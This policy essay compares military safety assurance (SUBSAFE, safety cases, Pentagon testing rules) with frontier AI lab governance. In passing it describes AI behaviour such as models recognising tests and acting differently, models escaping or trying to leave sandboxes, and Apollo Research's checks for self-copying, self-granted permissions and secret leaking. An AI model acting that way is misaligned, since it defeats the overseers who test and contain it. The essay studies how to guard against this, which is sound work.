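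The rule doesn't resolve the main disagreement with Anthropic. It bans altering a system after delivery, but it doesn't require a company to drop restrictions that were in the contract from the start or to sell the next version. The memorandum also directs agencies, so it binds labs mainly through the contracts those agencies write.

### How far one refusal binds

The Pentagon had a replacement supplier within hours, but replacing the software took much longer. The 180 days ended at the start of September, and on 11 September officials were still preparing to move the last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military continued to depend on Anthropic for about seven months after declaring the company a danger to its systems.

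One lab's refusal works only if the customer can't get something similar elsewhere. Suppose four labs could each do the job, and each had an 80% chance of holding to a limit under pressure. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If punishing the first lab cut each of the other three labs' chances to 60%, the chance that all three would hold would be about 22%.

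Anthropic's experience gave other labs good reason to be afraid. The company told the court that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone if the blocked measures were reinstated. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some OpenAI and Google employees still supported Anthropic by signing a brief in a personal capacity, according to the court docket reproduced in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

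A lab has more leverage when it offers something nobody else can. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned. But a government also has the most reason to compel a lab with a unique model, and Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

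By refusing, Anthropic avoided agreeing to something it thought unsafe and drew much more public attention to autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's own reviews had. The refusal doesn't appear to have reduced what the Pentagon can do. Before the dispute, the military was doing classified work with a model whose terms flatly banned lethal autonomous warfare. The published terms for its OpenAI replacement largely leave that decision to Pentagon policy.

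## Military practices that civilian labs could adopt

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a finished model. Labs also need firm limits on their own conduct, and six military practices could help to supply them:

1. Approval before development as well as before release, and again after a substantial change
2. Test data that an independent party holds
3. A rule that only more senior, named people may accept graver risks
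4. Written notice of every waiver to an outside body within a fixed time
5. A tester whose report the law requires before wide deployment
6. A shared record of failures and near misses

The armed forces don't follow all of these practices consistently. Submarines are a better example than AI of what a military can achieve when it takes such rules seriously.

### What the US Navy changed after the *Thresher*

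On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's explanation that a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Some acoustic experts doubt that a leak came first. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) explains that a leak at that depth would have been very loud, and recordings of the sinking contain no such noise.

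During the *Thresher*'s last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the tests didn't delay the vessel. The submarine went to sea even though 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests about 420 bad joints in all.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the sinking. The programme has a narrow purpose, which is to keep the hull watertight and make sure the submarine can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within that boundary the rules are severe, as Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes:

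- Workers sign for each job, and the Navy certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify. If the record of a weld is missing, the quality of the weld doesn't matter.
- One office manages cost and schedule, another sets technical standards, and a third audits compliance. Each can stop a certification until someone resolves its concern.
- Headquarters must receive a first report of any significant compliance problem within 24 hours.
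- Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. Since 1986 they have audited headquarters as well.

Even this programme grew lax for a while. Sullivan told Congress that reviews in the mid-1980s had found "an unacceptable level of complacency", and that staff had started to treat firm requirements as goals.

### How much of the record SUBSAFE explains

By Sullivan's count, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, and NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) confirms this for the programme's first 60 years. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in those 60 years.

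That comparison overstates the programme's effect. Leveson lists 15 losses up to 1963, not 16, and by Cox's accounts, six of those submarines sank after collisions and one after running aground, accidents SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented. Submarines had also evidently become safer before SUBSAFE began. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three in service, one after a battery fire, one after a collision, and the *Thresher*. At that rate of one every six years, it would have lost about ten in the next 60 years, which is still far more than the one it did lose.

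The 2005 crash of USS *San Francisco* is more direct evidence. The submarine hit an underwater mountain head-on, and one sailor died. Its front was badly damaged, but it didn't flood, and the crew surfaced and sailed it back to port.

The loss of the *Scorpion* may not show the danger of waivers, even though the Navy had postponed its SUBSAFE inspections and safety changes to get it back to sea sooner. Leveson thinks one of the submarine's own torpedoes probably exploded, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

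### Why a hull is easier to certify than a model

A lab can't simply copy SUBSAFE, because a language model lacks most of the features that make a hull possible to certify:

| | Submarine hull | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Flooding from which the crew can't recover | Many unrelated harms, from cyberattacks to bad medical advice |
| What inspectors can examine | Joints, valves and steel with known functions | Billions of learned numbers, most with no clear individual meaning |
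| Conditions of use | Water pressure, which engineers can calculate from the depth | Requests from millions of people, some of whom want to cause harm |
| Effect of a repair | Mostly local, so inspectors can recheck the parts that workers disturbed | Retraining for one task can change behaviour on others |
| Effect of being tested | None | The model may recognise the test and behave differently |

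SUBSAFE also doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence, because people usually can't verify them. A lab that applied this rule to model behaviour could certify hardly any models.

The equipment around a model is much more like a submarine hull than the model itself is. Engineers can list every network connection to a sandbox, check each setting and time how long the system takes to stop. If a second engineer had been required to inspect and sign off the connections before Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, they might well have noticed the error that connected the models to the internet. A lab could therefore draw a SUBSAFE-style boundary around its containment and use other methods for the model's behaviour.

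Leveson thinks private industry could adopt most of SUBSAFE. About 40,000 people work in the programme, many for private contractors. She says the main difference is in an organisation's basic goals, and that SUBSAFE works only because top managers side with the safety rules when programme managers complain about them. At a lab, the top managers are also the people who most need the next model to sell.

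NASA's attempt to learn from SUBSAFE suggests that civilian organisations can study a safety programme much faster than they can adopt it. NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). In January 2003, 40 Navy specialists spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center. About two weeks later, the space shuttle Columbia broke up, and the accident investigators then named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes that could be models for NASA.

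### Safety cases, from reactors to AI

When engineers can't reduce safety to a fixed list of requirements, they can use a safety case to argue that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators of energy and transport had mostly checked designs against detailed rules. After a series of accidents, critics argued that companies could follow those rules without thinking through what might go wrong.

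The disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, was one of the worst of these accidents, killing 167 people in July 1988. According to HSE, Britain's safety regulator, the government responded with regulations in 1992 that introduced safety cases for offshore installations. The British armed forces use safety cases widely too. Evidence from 2014 suggested that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn as one particular kind of diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also covers periodic reviews of the safety case during a project.

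British defence also produced the best-known failure of the safety case method. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment that had no fire suppression. A safety case from 2004–05 had found the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports his inquiry's findings about that safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved or badly handled, including the one that caused the fire.

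Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea.

It is hard to show that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that published data, for example from the North Sea, didn't support her claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) found little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider the method effective.

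Buhl and colleagues applied the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case to frontier models. In their example, a developer has to show that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer couldn't show this just by observing the model in use, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as evidence that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. Britain's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned them in their frameworks.

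Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases have lost the most important part of the aviation version. In aviation, the safety argument begins with design and continues until the aircraft is retired. They write that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In most AI safety cases, the lab argues that a finished model is ready for release because tests found nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues want labs to explain earlier choices as well, such as whether they removed dangerous biological information from the training data or chose a design whose reasoning people can't read.

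OpenAI's plan for safety documents during training partly answers this objection. But Haddon-Cave's warnings also apply to labs. He complained that auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the safety case was good. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance has the same limit.

### Approval before training and after major changes

Labs' rules are weakest before release, when a model can already do damage. Even OpenAI's two safety reviews don't cover the decision to start training.

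Executives can approve a plan before training starts, even though they can't yet judge the model's abilities. The plan would limit computing power, describe the containment, set the points at which staff must stop and test the model, and list the results that would end the run.

After release, a lab needs to decide which updates are large enough to require fresh approval. It could use the rule suggested by Buhl and colleagues' example, in which the developer's safety case allows in advance for extra training using up to about a tenth of the original computing power, and for a year of improvements in the tools around the model. Once the developer uses up either margin, it has to write a new safety case.

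Computing power is easy to measure, but a little retraining can make a large difference, as it did with the target recogniser and the combine harvesters, so a lab would also need other triggers, such as giving the model internet access. It could also borrow from SUBSAFE's repair procedure. Before anyone works on a critical part, a form identifies the job and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise, do and certify the work all sign it. For a small model update, the form might require only an hour of automated tests.

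The delay depends on whether training stops for the tests. If a lab paused for three days at each of four checkpoints, it would lose 12 days and leave very expensive computers idle. It could instead test a saved copy while training continued, which would add almost no delay but would let a dangerous run continue until the results came in.

### Test data that the lab never sees

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 withholds one set of test data from developers. The same rule would stop civilian labs from unintentionally training towards their own tests. On major programmes, the operational test director must approve any exception, so a manager under time pressure cannot release the data alone.

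Outside evaluators such as METR already bring some of their own tasks to the labs, and the US standards agency has its new platform, but labs don't have to use either before a release.

Test material is harder to keep secret from the developer of a language model than from the developer of a drone. A tester can show images to a drone's recognition software on a computer the developer never touches, but if a tester sends questions to a model on the lab's own servers, the lab can record them. To prevent this, the lab would have to either trust the tester with its most valuable files, so that the model could run on separate machines, or use a sealed system that neither side can read alone. Whoever holds the questions would also need many sets, at least one for each capability threshold, and would have to replace questions that leaked. A government institute would be the natural holder of the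 most dangerous questions, such as those on biological weapons.

The first sets might take months to build. After that, each round of testing could probably fit into a few days and could overlap with the lab's own evaluations.

### Senior signatures for serious risks

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, the more serious a risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it must be. At a lab, it can be unclear who accepted a particular risk, or whether anyone did.

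A lab could fix this with a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a standard tool in other industries. For the imaginary language model, each entry would state a danger, the evidence about it, what engineers had done to reduce it and who had accepted the remaining risk. A product manager might accept that the model sometimes refuses harmless chemistry questions. The head of safety might have to sign off on a known trick for getting partial help with malware, and only the board could accept any remaining chance that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

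Labs do some of this. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic put names or offices on large decisions, but not on each hazard.

The military grid does not work for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of a model ending humanity would look like an infinite risk, because the harm would be so great. British safety law deals with smaller dangers by requiring companies to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule is sensible for malware but less helpful for extinction, because almost no effort seems disproportionate to avoiding it.

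Senior approval may also be a weaker safeguard at a lab than in the Army. An Army acquisition executive is further from the project than its manager, while a lab's chief executive may have more to gain from the release than anyone who works on it. The military standard partly guards against this kind of pressure by requiring a user representative to agree to serious risks. A lab's users have no such representative, so the most serious decisions should go to a body outside management, such as Anthropic's trust. Most signatures would take hours and a board decision perhaps a week, but keeping the log up to date would take more work than signing it.

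### Notice of every waiver

Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving senior review. Lab executives rarely need a formal waiver, because they can interpret a rule so that it doesn't apply.

OpenAI read its framework that way for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public challenge came from an outside group, the Midas Project. Publishing every change to a framework doesn't reveal decisions about how to interpret it, because the rule stays the same.

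A useful notice rule would require labs to report disputed interpretations of a requirement as well as admitted exceptions to it. Otherwise, labs could avoid reporting an exception by not calling it a waiver. The notice would give the model, the requirement, the reason for the exception, the person who approved it and the date it ends. It could go to the European AI Office or a state regulator, with trade secrets marked as confidential.

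Thirty days is too long for software that millions of people may start using on the day it is released. SUBSAFE's 24-hour limit for compliance problems would be a better model. The Navy also has technical specialists approve any exceptions to the rules, after a full discussion, so that programme managers can't exempt their own projects. Labs could adopt this practice without waiting for a law.

This practice would take the least time of the six, since writing a notice takes an hour or two and the lab wouldn't have to wait for an answer. But because the lab could proceed without one, the notice couldn't stop a bad decision by itself.

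### A report that the law requires

In the United States, the operational test office must report on a major weapon before full-rate production. No outside evaluator of a lab has a comparable role. The embedded assessors in the pilot that OpenAI began in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot's protocols address independence by covering dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but OpenAI could still end the pilot.

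A legal version could follow the military distinction between early batches and full production. The lab could offer the model to a limited number of vetted customers during testing, and to everyone after the tester had reported. As in the military, the lab could go ahead even if the report was unfavourable, but regulators, customers and courts would know what the tester had told it. For models above the highest thresholds, a legislature might reasonably also require approval.

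The law would also have to cover large-scale use inside the lab, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, and a report filed just before the public launch would have come too late.

This practice would cause the longest delays. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and considered its results preliminary, so six weeks seems a more realistic minimum. A lab that released a major model every three months would spend almost half its time waiting, unless the tester started during training. The law would need an exception for urgent security fixes, because delaying them could leave users exposed for weeks.

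It would also need to protect the tester's budget. If a government cut the testing staff, as Hegseth did at the Pentagon's test office, the remaining testers would have to either delay every release or approve models they had barely examined, and labs would push them to approve.

### A shared record of near misses

Models from four labs are now known to have entered real companies' systems. If the first lab to notice had privately warned the others, they might have checked their own test environments sooner.

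Labs could model their incident reporting on SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy sends reports of significant problems to every organisation responsible for SUBSAFE work, and a first report of a compliance failure must include the apparent cause and any action already taken. Labs publish accounts of some failures, and OpenAI included incident response and disclosure in its November safety plans, but each company still chooses what to reveal. The Pentagon isn't a good model for AI incident reporting because its systems are only proposals in Congress.

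A neutral body could collect incident reports from labs in two steps. Within a day of an incident, a lab would send the others a short warning, such as "check whether your cybersecurity tests can reach the internet", and a full account once investigators understood the cause. Labs should also report near misses, because other labs can learn almost as much from a model that tried and failed to leave its sandbox as from one that got out, without anyone having been harmed.

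Companies would worry that a report could be used in a lawsuit or help a competitor. Leveson says shared safety information needs protection from other uses, though that protection shouldn't stop victims from suing over harm they can prove independently. The record would also have to be secret at first, because an account of how one model escaped could help someone attack another lab. Keeping the record would delay releases very little, except when a warning gave a lab good reason to stop.

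### Does military assurance need a fixed mission?

The main objection to adopting these practices is that military assurance works because armed forces know what a system is for and where they will use it. Testers can put a tank-hunting drone in a valley full of decoy tanks, but they have no equivalent test for a model that will write poems, diagnose engine faults and help with tax returns.

The objection that these practices depend on a known use is strongest against the independent test data and the required report, because a tester can measure only a small share of what a general-purpose model might do. But some of the most important questions about a model, such as whether it can break out of a sandbox or help an amateur make a biological weapon, matter whatever the customer bought it for. The other four practices depend much less on a known use, since an executive can sign to accept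 a risk, report a waiver or warn another lab without knowing how the next customer will use the model.

Military missions also change more than the objection implies. The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft from the 1960s, had been modified for decades when one caught fire over landlocked Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave lists the aircraft's increasing age and its heavier use in the years before the fire among the causes of the loss. The safety case failed partly because it relied more on old design documents than on how the RAF was using the aircraft.

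Good assurance means stating the conditions under which a safety argument holds and reopening the argument when they change. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts recommend that militaries look for new hazards before using an AI system in a new setting or after its surroundings change significantly. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case can cover open-ended public use, as long as it specifies who can access the model and how.

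A lab could therefore make separate safety arguments for a chatbot, an agent that controls a user's computer and a version for hospitals. It would still have to admit that it hadn't shown the model to be safe for every purpose. Labs' current practices don't show that either, and they provide less evidence about each specific use.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. A lab can start a hazard log or report its waivers on its own with little disadvantage. But if it alone waits six weeks for an outside report, a careless rival gains six weeks on it. The slower practices probably need a law, or at least an agreement among the leading labs.

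### What military testers could take from the labs

Military testers could also learn from the labs, most simply by publishing their results. Labs issue system cards with their models, including unfavorable results, while the Pentagon has taken its annual test reports off its website. CNAS's group recommends that states publish parts of their approach to testing military AI. An army could release a drone's error rates for buses and farm vehicles and withhold anything that would help an enemy hide a tank.

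The same experts urged special attention to language models, including the effects of fine-tuning and of connecting them to outside documents. The labs' tests could help, since the Pentagon's test manual leaves out generative AI. Apollo Research suggests checking whether a model would try to copy itself out of a system, give itself extra permissions or secretly pass on classified material because it disapproved of what it saw, all of which an ordinary test of a planning tool would probably miss.

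Capability thresholds may be the most valuable practice to borrow. They could extend senior review to software that officials don't classify as a weapon, such as the model that drafts strike plans, which now escapes it. A threshold would depend on what the software can do. If a model could find and rank a hundred targets an hour without help, for example, it would need an operational test even if its official purpose was to summarise reports.
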